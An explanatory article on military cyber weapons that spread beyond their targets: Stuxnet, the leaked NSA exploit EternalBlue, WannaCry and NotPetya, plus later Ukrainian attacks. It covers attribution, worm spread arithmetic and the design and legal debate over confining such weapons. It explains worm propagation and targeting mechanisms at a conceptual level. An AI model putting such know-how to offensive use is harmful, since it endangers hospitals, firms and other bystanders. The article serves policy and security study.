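# Military cyber weapons that escaped their intended scope, from Stuxnet to WannaCry

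## What these weapons are and what happened, 2009 to 2017

A cyber weapon is software built to damage, disrupt or spy on a computer system. Armed forces and their intelligence agencies have made such software for about twenty years, and between 2009 and 2017 some of it ended up on computers of no military interest. Stuxnet, which sabotaged a uranium enrichment plant in Iran, turned up in more than 155 countries. A group of hackers published break-in tools belonging to the US National Security Agency (NSA). Two outbreaks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, then used one of those tools, EternalBlue, and disabled computers at British and American hospitals, a parcel carrier, a large drug maker and many other places. People cite these cases when they argue about whether anyone can confine such a weapon to its target.

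### The parts of a cyber weapon

Suppose a dental clinic has twelve Windows computers that share a printer, and each runs a service that accepts print jobs from the others. A programming mistake in that service lets a badly formed print job make the computer run instructions hidden in the job. The mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider make software do something it should not. Code that sends such a print job to get in is an exploit. As long as the service's maker does not know about the mistake, the vulnerability is a zero-day, and the clinic cannot install a repair because nobody has written one. Once the maker finds out, it can issue a repair, called a patch, but a clinic remains vulnerable until it installs the patch.

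A cyber weapon combines a way into a computer with a payload, the part that produces the effect. On a dentist's computer, the payload might copy the patient records. It might instead scramble them and demand money for the key, which makes the program ransomware, or destroy them beyond recovery, which makes it a wiper. A wiper can also display a ransom demand, but paying it won't bring the records back.

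A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without a person directing each step. In an office with twelve computers, a worm on the receptionist's computer could send a malicious print job to the other eleven. Each of those would then send it to every machine within reach, perhaps including a laptop that somebody takes home. Some programmers add a kill switch, which stops the program when a certain condition is met.

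One way Stuxnet spread through office networks was by exploiting a flaw in the Windows printing service, according to a February 2011 dossier from Symantec, the American security company that analyzed the worm. A security magazine had published details of the flaw in April 2009. Microsoft released a patch on 14 September 2010, leaving the published flaw unpatched for about 17 months.

### Why anyone uses a worm

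Stuxnet's target was the enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spin uranium gas at very high speed. Small industrial computers control the machinery, and engineers program them from ordinary Windows computers, most of which have no network connection. Security specialists call this separation an air gap. A program can cross it only on something a person carries, such as a USB stick, and its makers cannot know in advance which stick or which person that will be. Symantec's analysts thought Stuxnet may therefore have needed to copy itself to eventually reach the right engineer's computer.

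The air gap also prevents attackers from steering the weapon remotely. Stuxnet's makers ran a server from which they could send orders to infected computers with an internet connection, but the target computer was unlikely to have one. So they had to decide months in advance what the program would do, and build in every function needed for the sabotage. They also let newer versions pass from one infected machine to another inside the local network.

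Stuxnet looked for a particular configuration of Siemens control equipment before it changed anything. D'Ascanio (2015), a teaching case in the Red Cross's online casebook, reprints an analysis of what it did next by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. In one attack sequence, the payload raised the frequency that drives the centrifuges to as much as 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes, against a normal 1,064. It then waited about 27 days and lowered the frequency towards 2 hertz for 50 minutes, with the warning systems shut off. Writing such an attack required detailed knowledge of the plant. Symantec guessed that five to ten core developers, not counting testers and managers, worked for perhaps six months with a replica of the equipment.

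Worms have uses besides crossing air gaps. In April 2026, researchers at the security company SentinelOne described fast16, a sabotage program from 2005 that corrupts the results of high-precision calculations. According to The Hacker News (2026), the researchers think its makers had it copy itself so that computers across a facility would produce the same wrong answers. An engineer who repeated a calculation on a colleague's machine would not notice the error.

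In 2017 the attraction of a worm was its speed and reach. The victims' computers were already on networks, and a worm could spread through them faster than officials could organize a response. At a White House briefing that December, Jeanette Manfra of the US Department of Homeland Security said the first reports of WannaCry came from partners in the Asia-Pacific region. By mid-afternoon on the day of the outbreak, she had the major internet providers on the phone or in the room. By nine that evening, well after the worm had reached British hospitals, more than 30 companies had joined the calls.

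### A short chronology

Fast16, a weapon of the same kind, is several years older than Stuxnet. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, judged it almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States. But the events that people argue about start in 2009. The Stuxnet dates below are Symantec's. The dates for the leak, the patch and WannaCry come from Kulkarni, Patil and colleagues (2018), in *EternalBlue*, a technical study by researchers at the Indian security company Quick Heal.

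- 22 June 2009: Stuxnet's makers finished the oldest version that Symantec had at the time. Twelve hours later it was on a computer at the first of five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. (A still older version, which someone had uploaded to a virus-scanning website in 2007, came to light afterwards.)
- March and April 2010: the makers released two further versions.
- 17 June 2010: VirusBlokAda, a small security company in Belarus, reported the worm, and outside analysts began to study it.
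- August 2016: a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers made its first known release of NSA material.
- 14 March 2017: Microsoft issued a patch for the vulnerability that EternalBlue uses.
- 14 April 2017: the Shadow Brokers published their fifth batch, 30 exploits and seven other tools, with EternalBlue among them.
- 12 May 2017: WannaCry, a ransomware worm carrying EternalBlue, began to spread. It infected more than 230,000 computers before a British researcher tripped its kill switch. The patch had been out for 59 days.
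- 27 June 2017: NotPetya broke out in Ukraine and went on to companies around the world. It looked like ransomware, but its victims had no means of recovering their data, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in an assessment that Help Net Security, in *UK government officially blames Russia for NotPetya attack*, quoted.

### Who made them, and how firmly anyone knows

All of these programs count as military-origin, meaning that armed forces or their intelligence agencies made or commissioned them. The evidence for this varies in quality.

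The evidence of who wrote Stuxnet consists of journalism. On 1 June 2012 David Sanger of The New York Times reported, in an article excerpted by D'Ascanio, that the NSA and a secret Israeli unit had written the worm under a programme code-named Olympic Games. He cited unnamed participants. Within days The Washington Post also credited American and Israeli experts, and Small Wars Journal set the two stories side by side in *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012). The NSA is part of the US Department of Defense, and SecurityWeek, in *Obama Ordered Use of Stuxnet, Acceleration of Cyber Attacks Against Iran*, identifies the Israeli unit in Sanger's account as Unit 8200 of the Israeli armed forces. When the articles appeared, the US government had never admitted using a cyber weapon, and the analysts who dissected the code had not determined who wrote it.

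Separate reporting by two newspapers is good evidence of who made the worm, but the details are less certain. Sanger's sources said that Iran lost nearly 1,000 centrifuges a few weeks after the worm was discovered in the summer of 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security dated the removal of about 1,000 centrifuges to late 2009 or early 2010. Either Iran suffered two losses of about the same size or someone misremembered the date.

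EternalBlue's origin is less disputed. Kulkarni and colleagues describe it as an NSA exploit. The Christian Science Monitor reported in *North Korea is blamed for global ransomware attack* that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared its theft to the US military losing some Tomahawk missiles.

On 19 December 2017 Thomas Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry and said that Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan had seen the American analysis and agreed. He cited technical links to earlier North Korean tools and infrastructure but kept part of the evidence secret, and he conceded that how the North Koreans operate "is often a little mysterious". In February 2021 prosecutors unsealed an indictment that placed three programmers in units of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, a North Korean military intelligence agency, and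 listed the creation of WannaCry among the acts of their conspiracy, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, in *3 North Korean Military Hackers Indicted in Wide-Ranging Scheme to Commit Cyber-attacks*.

The public case on NotPetya is the most detailed. In February 2018 the UK Foreign Office, in *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*, published its cyber security centre's finding that the Russian military was "almost certainly responsible". The White House also blamed the Russian military, without qualification. President Putin's office "categorically" denied it and complained of a campaign without proof, as The Washington Times (2018) reported. In October 2020 a US grand jury charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, the military intelligence agency of Russia's General Staff. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged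 in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* (2020), lists the accused individually and alleges that four of them wrote components of NotPetya. Both indictments are accusations that prosecutors have yet to prove at trial. Still, governments that put names and job descriptions in a court filing have committed themselves further than officials who talk to a reporter anonymously. Stuxnet has the weakest official attribution of these cases, but the fullest inside account.

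### Four things that "escape" can mean

Writers on these cases use the word "escape" for quite different events, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from running them together.

One is spread beyond the target, where copies of the program reach systems that its makers did not aim at. This can be harmless. Symantec called Stuxnet's infections outside the target organisations "collateral damage", but the sabotage routine stayed idle on those machines, and an idle copy requires little more than removal. It seems better to keep that term for actual harm.

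A weapon can also escape through loss of the tool, when other people obtain the program or exploit itself by theft, sale or publication. This can happen even if no one has launched the weapon.

Using a cyber weapon also reveals how it works. Unlike a bomb, which destroys itself, the program leaves working copies on its victims' disks, and anyone with the skill can take them apart. Symantec's public dossier described Stuxnet's components function by function. Even just knowing that a USB stick can carry sabotage across an air gap helps the next attacker. Analysts later found IRONGATE, a program that imitated some of Stuxnet's methods and clearly had different authors.

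In the last case, the makers release a weapon that they know, or should know, will spread beyond its target. The code has not malfunctioned, so "escape" is a misnomer.

The cases differ on these points. Stuxnet spread beyond its target and exposed its methods, though nobody had stolen it. EternalBlue was a tool that the NSA lost, but it is an exploit and cannot spread by itself. WannaCry's makers used it in their worm, and had no particular target for the worm to spread beyond if Bossert was right that the victims' defences, not the attackers' intentions, decided who suffered. NotPetya was aimed at Ukraine's government, banks and energy companies, and the British government blamed its "indiscriminate design" for carrying it further.

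### Three views of what went wrong

Some people conclude that makers cannot control a weapon that spreads by itself. This worry is older than Stuxnet's discovery. In 2009 the National Academies report *Technology, Policy, Law, and Ethics of U.S. Cyberattack Capabilities* compared cyberattacks with bombs and missiles. It said that the indirect effects of a cyberattack usually matter more than the direct ones, and that the attacker usually needs more intelligence about the target. A worm makes both problems worse, because its makers have to predict how it will behave on networks they have never seen.

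Others hold that spread is a design choice. They point out that Stuxnet did physical damage only at Natanz because its makers wrote checks to restrict it, and that programmers have put limits on self-copying code for decades. On this view, NotPetya's makers could have done the same but did not bother or did not want to.

A third camp blames intelligence agencies that discover a vulnerability and keep it secret for their own use. Smith argued after WannaCry that they should tell the software's maker instead. While the other two camps argue about the people who launch a weapon, Smith's complaint concerns an agency that may never have attacked the eventual victims.

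A scholar writing at War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, suggested that fears about these weapons may be exaggerated and their effects temporary, while acknowledging that copycats and operations that go wrong might do lasting damage.

These people disagree largely about facts. Officials told Sanger that a programming error let Stuxnet out of Natanz, which supports the view that control is impossible. If its makers accepted that it would spread widely in order to cross the air gap, that supports the view that the spread was a design choice. The case against secrecy depends on how much of the 2017 damage EternalBlue accounts for, given that a patch was available before either outbreak. It also matters whether North Korea's programmers launched WannaCry or lost control of it during a test, and whether the GRU's officers expected NotPetya to spread beyond Ukraine. How worrying all this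 is depends on the size of the damage, for which the published figures are rough, and on whether worms that people wrote line by line are a good guide to weapons that AI systems will operate.

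## The case that makers cannot control self-spreading weapons

Set out as premises, the pessimistic argument combines claims that different authors have made separately:

1. The makers of a worm cannot map every connection between the target's network and the rest of the world.
2. The worm will therefore run on computers, and under conditions, that its makers never tested.
3. It copies itself faster than people can notice a problem and respond.
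4. Once copies are on other people's machines, the makers cannot recall them.

Conclusion: anyone who releases a worm gives up control of where it goes and what it does there.

### The evidence for each step

Networks change too often for an outsider's map to stay accurate. A 2009 National Academies study describes a submarine whose administrative network has no internet connection at sea but may get one in port. If the crew later links that network to the one that runs weapons and propulsion, software can travel from the internet to the controls in two steps, weeks apart. The study says the outcome of a cyberattack is highly uncertain because tiny details of configuration can decide it, and that collateral damage might be very hard to estimate.

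American planners reportedly held back some cyberattacks on Serbian and Iraqi military networks in the 1990s and in 2003 for fear that the code would spread through the internet, according to the Hudson Institute's *Law and the Worm*. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, describes a more dangerous way for code to spread, from a country's non-nuclear military systems to its nuclear-related ones.

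*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Paul Scharre, 2016) gives the fullest treatment of untested conditions. It concerns physical weapons that would choose their own targets, but much of what it says about software also applies to cyber weapons. According to figures Scharre cites, rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code, so a program of 10,000 lines would still contain one to five. When eight F-22 fighters first flew to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. The designers knew about the date line, but their tests had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

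Rare faults also become more likely as a worm spreads. Scharre points out that even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is unsafe for a weapon that has millions of encounters. At that rate, a worm on 100,000 computers would go wrong on about ten of them. Because the copies are identical, a fault that depends on a common setting would appear wherever people use that setting.

Scharre measures danger by "damage potential", the harm a system could do after it starts to fail and before a person can correct it. He compares two weapons that home in on radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that an operator has picked. The Harpy circles over a wide area for more than two and a half hours, looking for a radar to dive into. If both mistook civilian equipment for a radar, the Harpy would have far more chances to hit some, and its operators might be unable to call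 it back. A Harpy can destroy only one thing and cannot stay up forever, but a worm can keep hitting new targets indefinitely unless its makers write in a limit.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made a broader forecast in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security. He expects AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems to bring accidents, emergent effects and sabotage, so that the American security establishment "will lose control of what it creates". He argues that deterrence will not solve this because it discourages enemies but does not prevent mistakes. He also sees little and declining benefit in keeping a "human in the loop", a person who must approve the machine's actions.

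Scharre places more value on human supervision. American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003 despite human supervision, but the crews then halted the system before it could shoot down more. The disagreement hardly matters for worms, because nobody approves each copy.

Little of this case rests on Stuxnet. The National Academies committee reported before the worm was discovered, and its American examples are hypothetical because it had no specific information about real American capabilities. Scharre does not mention Stuxnet, and neither does the summary of *Technology Roulette*. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), which is based on Danzig's report and an interview with him, presents Stuxnet as an example of control, since it was tailored to one target and had a built-in off switch. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026)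 cites it only to illustrate that software can operate machinery. Misha Glenny, who writes about cybercrime, does use Stuxnet as a warning, arguing in The Kurzweil Library's *A weapon we can’t control* that virus developers generally lose control of what they release. The security company Kaspersky reached a similar judgement about Stuxnet's makers.

### The arithmetic of speed

The best measurements of a fast worm come from Slammer, also called Sapphire, which attacked Microsoft database servers on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, compared its growth with a model that treats a worm like an infection in a closed population. Let N be the number of vulnerable computers and I the number that have the worm. Let β be the number of new infections that each copy causes per unit of time while nearly all the vulnerable computers are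 still clean. Then

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

The part in brackets is the share of vulnerable computers that the worm has not yet reached. This share is close to 1 at the start, so infections grow exponentially and double in a time of ln 2/β. Later, most infection attempts hit machines that already have the worm, and the number of infections levels off.

A worm that starts on one machine reaches 100,000 after about 17 doublings, which takes about 17 hours if the number of infected machines doubles every hour. Moore and colleagues measured a doubling time of 8.5 seconds for Slammer, give or take a second, and 37 minutes for Code Red, a worm from 2001.

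| Worm | Doubling time | From 1 machine to 100,000 | From 1,000 machines to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 2.4 minutes | 56 seconds |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 10 hours | 4 hours |
| Hypothetical | 1 hour | 17 hours | 6.6 hours |

These times are for a worm spreading unhindered among far more than 100,000 vulnerable machines. Slammer may have had fewer to infect. Moore and colleagues counted about 75,000 victims, though they thought the true number was higher.

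The right-hand column is the relevant comparison for human response, because nobody responds to a worm while it is on a single machine. If defenders noticed a worm when it had infected 1,000 machines and needed an hour to block it, the hypothetical worm would have reached about 2,000 machines by then, and Slammer would have run out of machines to infect.

An hour is a realistic figure. Many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within that time, and the worm was unusually easy to block because it used a network port that hardly anything else needed. But the blocking only relieved congestion, because nearly every vulnerable machine was infected before the first filters went up.

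The accidents that Scharre describes took a similar time to diagnose, even with trained people watching the system. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another had stuck open. Astronauts and ground controllers needed 17 minutes to find out what had gone wrong on Apollo 13.

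Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic. Stock markets have a similar safeguard in "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices drop too quickly. American regulators pursued them after the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent within minutes in May 2010. Scharre notes that no outside authority can pause a war in this way.

Slammer spread so fast because the whole worm fitted into one 404-byte packet. An infected computer could send about 4,000 packets a second on average without waiting for replies, whereas Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer. Slammer sent its packets to random addresses out of roughly 4.3 billion, of which about 75,000 belonged to vulnerable machines. Each copy would therefore cause about 4,000 × 75,000 / 4.3 billion, or 0.07, infections a second, which gives a doubling time of ten seconds,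 close to the measured one.

The published figures differ slightly, though not by enough to matter to a human defender. Moore and colleagues estimated that each copy infected seven machines a minute, which in this model means a doubling every six seconds rather than the 8.5 they gave. Their figure is about 60 divided by 7, which is the average wait between one copy's infections.

The model also overestimates the worm's later growth. With 8.5-second doublings, Slammer would have reached 90 percent of 75,000 machines in under three minutes. Moore and colleagues could say only that it did so within ten minutes, and they saw growth slow after about three minutes as the worm's traffic clogged the networks.

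### Worms that do not scan the internet

Random scanning works when a large number of vulnerable machines are open to the internet. *Effectiveness of SCADA System Security Used Within Critical Infrastructure* (2020), a study of industrial control systems, notes that Stuxnet relied on local networks and USB sticks instead. On a dental clinic's network of twelve computers, a worm has no computers left to infect after four doublings. It can then spread only when somebody takes an infected laptop or USB stick to another network, which might happen that afternoon or next month. No single β describes this spread, because how fast the worm moves between networks depends on people's habits.

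Even if Stuxnet had reached 100,000 machines in the 360 days between its June 2009 version and its discovery, the number of infected machines would have doubled about every three weeks on average, which gives people plenty of time to act. Outsiders didn't act because they didn't know the worm existed. Its makers did know, so the claim that worms spread faster than people can respond can't explain why they would have lost control. They might instead have lacked information about where the copies were, or a way to reach them.

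A worm can also be both fast and stealthy. Moore and colleagues imagined one that spreads as fast as Slammer, stops scanning after ten minutes and then lies dormant on 75,000 machines. They thought just identifying such an attack would probably take hours or days, and that many of the infected machines might never be found.

### Faulty software and faulty weapons

Much of the argument applies to any program. Nobody knows who wrote Slammer, and it had no destructive payload. Its author made errors in two places in the random number generator, so each copy could reach only part of the internet. The outbreak covered the rest because different copies started from different points. These were ordinary programming errors, and the author presumably never noticed their effect.

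Scharre's belief that some failures are inevitable comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that when many parts interact in complicated ways, with little slack between them, accidents may be rare but will eventually happen. A rival school studies "high-reliability organisations", which operate dangerous technology with very few accidents. Research on military technology draws on the debate between the two schools, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents. Scharre's own paper includes an example that supports the rival school. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, then started a strict safety programme. By 2003, it had lost no submarines certified under that programme.

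Scharre doubts that many other forces could match this. A worm's makers face a further difficulty because they do not own the computers it will run on, so they cannot inspect them from end to end as the Navy can inspect its own submarine.

Secrecy makes the problem worse for weapons. A software company can give a trial version to thousands of customers and fix what breaks, but the makers of a secret worm can't do that without revealing it. They can build a replica of the target, as Symantec supposed Stuxnet's makers had, but it will resemble only the equipment their spies have described and won't include every contractor's laptop the worm might infect on the way.

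Danzig told Breaking Defense that companies can try out self-driving cars on public roads, but military testers cannot really reproduce what an enemy will do. The enemy may also start patching the vulnerabilities that a weapon depends on, which gives the attacker a reason to launch it before it stops working, even if testing is incomplete.

Secrecy still makes a worm hard to control after its launch. A government can't warn unintended victims, as a company would warn customers about a faulty product, without admitting to the attack and alerting the target.

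### Recall, and what stray copies do

The claim that makers cannot recall copies is too strong. The National Academies committee noted that a payload that can communicate with its makers can receive updates from them, and criminals have found ways to keep that contact open. In some networks of hijacked computers, a machine that loses touch with its controllers starts trying random-looking domain names. The criminals know how the program generates the names, so they can regain control by registering one shortly before the machine tries it. This works only for machines that can get online. Behind an air gap, the makers have to rely on built-in limits, which can only cover problems they thought of.

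The conclusion also doesn't follow from the four premises. If they are all true, makers cannot be sure where a worm will go, but it won't necessarily do harm there, because a payload can be selective, as Stuxnet's was.

Slammer is the best evidence that a worm can do harm without a payload. Airlines cancelled some flights. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), a journal article by Moore, Paxson and the same colleagues, reports that some of Bank of America's cash machines failed, as did data-entry terminals for the emergency telephone service in Bellevue, Washington. Most of the disruption came from infected machines sending packets as fast as they could, which filled the connections they shared with other computers or crashed network equipment. A programmer can set a lower rate without knowing which machines the worm will reach, but the code that sets it can have bugs too.

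## The case that spread is a design choice

Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin, American specialists in computer security and policy, argued in 2017 that the internet's early worms had given cyber weapons a misleading reputation. Those worms were designed to spread widely. A government can instead design a weapon to hit a single target, and by 2017 several governments had done so.

Their case rests on the division between a weapon's way in, which may reach thousands of computers, and its payload, which may do its work on only one. A weapon is capable of discriminate use, in their view, if it meets two conditions:

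1. Attackers can direct it at targets they have designated.
2. When they do, it keeps significant harm to anyone else to a minimum.

A worm's makers could meet both without knowing every computer it will reach.

### What the makers have to know

The makers do need to know the target in detail. An internet address may be enough to send a weapon to its target, but addresses get reassigned. Once the weapon arrives, it should check its surroundings against a description supplied by spies, such as the model of a controller or, ideally, the serial numbers of the equipment. If nobody can control the weapon remotely, it has to collect this information itself. Bellovin, Landau and Lin compare this to a smart bomb whose camera also looks for children near the target.

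Dependencies are harder to discover. Suppose attackers wipe a foreign ministry's mail server without knowing that the health ministry also uses it. The weapon has hit the machine they chose, and checking that machine's configuration would not have prevented the harm. Partial damage can be worse than destruction, because other systems may cope with a lost connection but keep working with corrupted data.

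### Attacks that stayed with their targets

The paper's evidence is a handful of attacks that did no significant damage beyond the intended victims. They stayed contained for different reasons, only some of which involve design.

In Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008, attackers flooded websites and servers with traffic until they stopped responding. A flood goes where its senders point it and doesn't copy itself onto the victim's machines, but it can still disrupt service for others. If 10,000 home computers each sent 10 megabits a second, they would aim 100 gigabits a second at a website whose connection might carry half a gigabit. The excess could clog the internet provider's equipment and cut off other customers. In October 2016, a flood aimed at Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, kept many people from reaching Twitter, Spotify and The New York Times.

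The wiper Shamoon began erasing disks at the oil company Saudi Aramco at 11:08 on 15 August 2012. It hit more than 30,000 machines, according to Zero Day's *Second Wiper Attack Strikes Systems in Ukraine and Two Neighboring Countries* (2022). Shamoon spread through shared network drives, which kept it inside the company. An insider had apparently installed it on the office network, not the separate one that ran oil production. The layout of Aramco's networks therefore prevented much of the possible spread, whether or not the attackers had counted on it.

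In the 2014 attack on Sony, people chose the targets. The attackers, whom the paper identifies as North Korean, got in with deceptive emails and spent months exploring the network and deciding what to destroy before a worm erased the disks.

That leaves Stuxnet as the only weapon in the comparison that had to find its target unsupervised, which makes it the only real test of whether a selective payload can make up for wide spread. Its success shows that this is possible, but a single case is little evidence of how often it would work.

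### Ways to hold a weapon back

A maker who wants to limit a weapon has several means available, and can combine them.

| Means | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the target's configuration | The payload acting on machines that don't match | Copies spreading, or harm to a bystander whose machine matches |
| Payload that only the target's own data can decrypt | The same, plus strangers reading or reusing the payload | Copies spreading, or reuse of the part that gets in |
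| Expiry date | Copies spreading or acting long afterwards | Anything that happens before the date |
| Limit on copying | Spread beyond a set number of steps or range of addresses | Harm to bystanders within the limit |
| Stop command | Further action on machines that can receive it | Anything on machines that are offline |
| Intrusion directed by hand | Copies going where nobody sent them | Harm to others who depend on the chosen system |

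A configuration check is just an instruction in the program. An analyst can read it to learn what the weapon is looking for, and a copycat can delete it. The makers of Gauss, a spying program that came to light in 2012, avoided both problems by encrypting one of its payloads and leaving out the key. Kaspersky's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* describes how the program tries to construct the key on each computer it reaches:

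1. It lists the folders where Windows looks for programs, along with certain folders of installed software, and combines the entries in pairs.
2. It adds a fixed string of data to each pair and runs the result through a scrambling function 10,000 times.
3. If the outcome matches a value stored in the program, it repeats the process on that pair with a different fixed string, which yields the key.

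Nobody has a practical way to reverse the scrambling and recover the folder names from the stored value. An outsider has to guess the names, and the 10,000 rounds of scrambling slow down every guess. Kaspersky tried millions of combinations, failed, and asked the public for help. It could say only that one folder's name probably began with a letter from a script such as Arabic or Hebrew, or with a symbol such as "~".

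*On Gauss* (2012), a post on a cryptography blog, guesses that the designers encrypted the payload because researchers had quickly taken apart Stuxnet's. If so, they were protecting their own secret at least as much as any bystander. The encryption also did not protect the other people whose computers Gauss reached. Gauss's infected USB sticks exploited a Windows flaw that Stuxnet had also used, and they collected and stored information about whatever machine they were plugged into.

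Limits on copying can be weaker than they look. Suppose each USB stick stops spreading the malware after infecting three computers. If each of those computers infects one new stick, the number of new victims triples at every step and passes 100,000 at the eleventh. A counter that drops by one at each step and stops the copying at zero does cap the total. With four steps, the total is 3 + 9 + 27 + 81, or 120 computers.

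An expiry date limits how far a weapon spreads only if it spreads slowly. Even a one-day limit would have come too late to reduce the number of machines Slammer infected, though it would have ended the traffic sooner.

The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), a think tank, cites the SolarWinds operation as an example of attackers using a stop command. Russian hackers hid a backdoor in a software product used by many organisations, and later sent a kill switch to 99 percent of their targets, giving up their own access. DGAP recommends limiting automation in cyber operations, but concedes that a weapon less able to spread may also be less potent.

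### Indiscriminate weapons in law

The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks with weapons that an attacker cannot aim at a specific military target, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross treats the ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a study by international lawyers of how existing law governs cyber operations, applies the same test to software.

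Under the US Defense Department's manual, a weapon is inherently indiscriminate if it is *incapable* of being used in line with the principles of distinction and proportionality. Distinction means aiming only at military targets. Proportionality means that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Bellovin, Landau and Lin emphasize the word "incapable". A rifle, for example, is a lawful weapon even if someone fires it into a crowd.

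Whether software is indiscriminate by nature depends on both the code and the network. A worm that erases every Windows computer it can reach would be plainly unlawful in war if released on the open internet. On an isolated network that only an enemy's air defences use, every machine it could reach might be a legitimate target, so the worm is arguably not indiscriminate by nature. If it also reliably checked the target's configuration, it could be used lawfully in many more situations.

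Bellovin, Landau and Lin also ask that the copying itself not disrupt other people's computers. They think Stuxnet would meet this condition and the Morris worm would not. The Morris worm reached about 6,000 machines, or a tenth of the internet, in 1988.

Article 36 of the Protocol requires its members to review new weapons for legality. But the law of war applies only in armed conflict, so it offers little protection against sabotage in peacetime. The law has also been slow to deal with weapons that run unsupervised. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, complain that lawyers discuss cyber operations and autonomous weapons separately. They note that the Tallinn Manual recognises that worms can act autonomously but does not examine the implications.

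### Objections

Dave Aitel, an American security specialist, criticized a draft of the paper in *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons* (Aitel, July 2016). He objected that its definition lumps spying together with attack, and that two parts are too few to describe a real tool. Such a tool also has to stay hidden, gain privileges, move through the network and communicate with its operators.

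This complicates the paper's scheme but does not undermine its main claim, which Aitel thought the paper understated. Software, unlike a bomb, can target only people who wear red shirts, and only on Tuesdays. Aitel says modern toolkits depend on such rules, if only to avoid detection.

Aitel was much less convincing on reuse. Bellovin, Landau and Lin worried that others would recover a used weapon and use it for their own purposes. Aitel replied that nobody could point to a case where this had caused real trouble, even after the source code of Hacking Team, a seller of surveillance software, became public. Less than ten months later, WannaCry spread using an exploit stolen from the NSA.

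Aitel also asked why anyone should fear the spread of these weapons if using them takes so much skill and intelligence about the target. The paper's division of a weapon into parts suggests that most of the difficulty lies in aiming it, so someone who doesn't care whom they hit can take the part that breaks into systems and attach a crude payload.

A more serious weakness is that the paper predates WannaCry and NotPetya and draws its examples from attacks that had stayed contained. NotPetya, now the main counterexample, doesn't refute the claim that makers *can* confine a weapon to its targets, but that claim could be true however often they fail to do so. The paper acknowledges that such a weapon may take significantly more effort to build. Stuxnet's makers had a selfish reason to make that effort, since damage elsewhere would have drawn attention to a weapon that needed to stay hidden for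 months. A wiper's damage is obvious as soon as it works, so its makers have less to gain from sparing bystanders.

Even an idle copy that leaves the owner's files intact can take time to clean up. Bellovin, Landau and Lin themselves point out that the standard advice after a break-in is to wipe the disk and reinstall everything, whatever the intruder seems to have done. If that takes two hours for each of 100,000 idle copies, the total is 200,000 hours, or about 100 working years. The draft that Aitel reviewed called for minimizing "negative effects" on others, while the published version calls for minimizing "significant" ones. Under the published wording, a maker can call a cleanup of this size acceptable because no single victim loses much.

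### Ukraine, February 2022

Two operations around the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine can test the argument, which was made without knowledge of them. In one, attackers used a worm that seems to have stayed within the networks where they placed it. The other used no worm but cut off far more people outside Ukraine than inside.

HermeticWiper struck on the afternoon of 23 February, hours before the invasion. ESET (2022), the Slovak security company that first reported it, found it on hundreds of systems in at least five Ukrainian organisations. The attackers pushed it out through the network's own administration tools in one organisation and used a worm that ESET named HermeticWizard in another.

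The worm collected addresses that the infected computer already knew and tried to connect only to those on the local network. An optional setting made it also try the other addresses in the same block, up to 254 of them, but the worm did not pass this setting on to its copies. After trying to spread, it ran the wiper, which stopped the computer from starting and therefore from infecting others later.

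The address check was clearly deliberate, but the worm may have stayed contained partly because it was bad at spreading. One of its two methods tried logins from a list of eight usernames and three passwords, which ESET thought unlikely to work even on poorly protected networks. A local address also shows only that a machine is on the same network, not who owns it, so a contractor who connects remotely may appear local too.

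The wiper did reach machines in Latvia and Lithuania that belonged to two contractors for the Ukrainian government. Symantec found no infections on the same firms' computers in Ukraine. Vikram Thakur of Symantec told Zero Day that the attack looked "extremely targeted" and that the attackers did not care where the organisations were located. If Thakur was right, the wiper crossed a border without spreading beyond its target. MITRE's *HermeticWiper* (2022), a public record last updated in October 2025, lists no other countries.

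ESET could not link the wiper to any known group. Microsoft later assessed with moderate confidence that a group the US government identifies as the GRU's Unit 74455 was linked to the break-ins, according to NATO CCDCOE's *HermeticWiper malware attack (2022)*. American prosecutors had already charged officers of the same unit over NotPetya, one of the most widely spread weapons on record. If both attributions are correct, the unit later used a worm with a limit on its reach, as one would expect if spread is a choice.

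About twelve hours after HermeticWiper appeared, attackers began to disrupt KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. They had entered through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the part of the network that operators use to manage customers' modems. From there they sent commands to large numbers of modems at once, overwriting data the modems needed to connect. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe.

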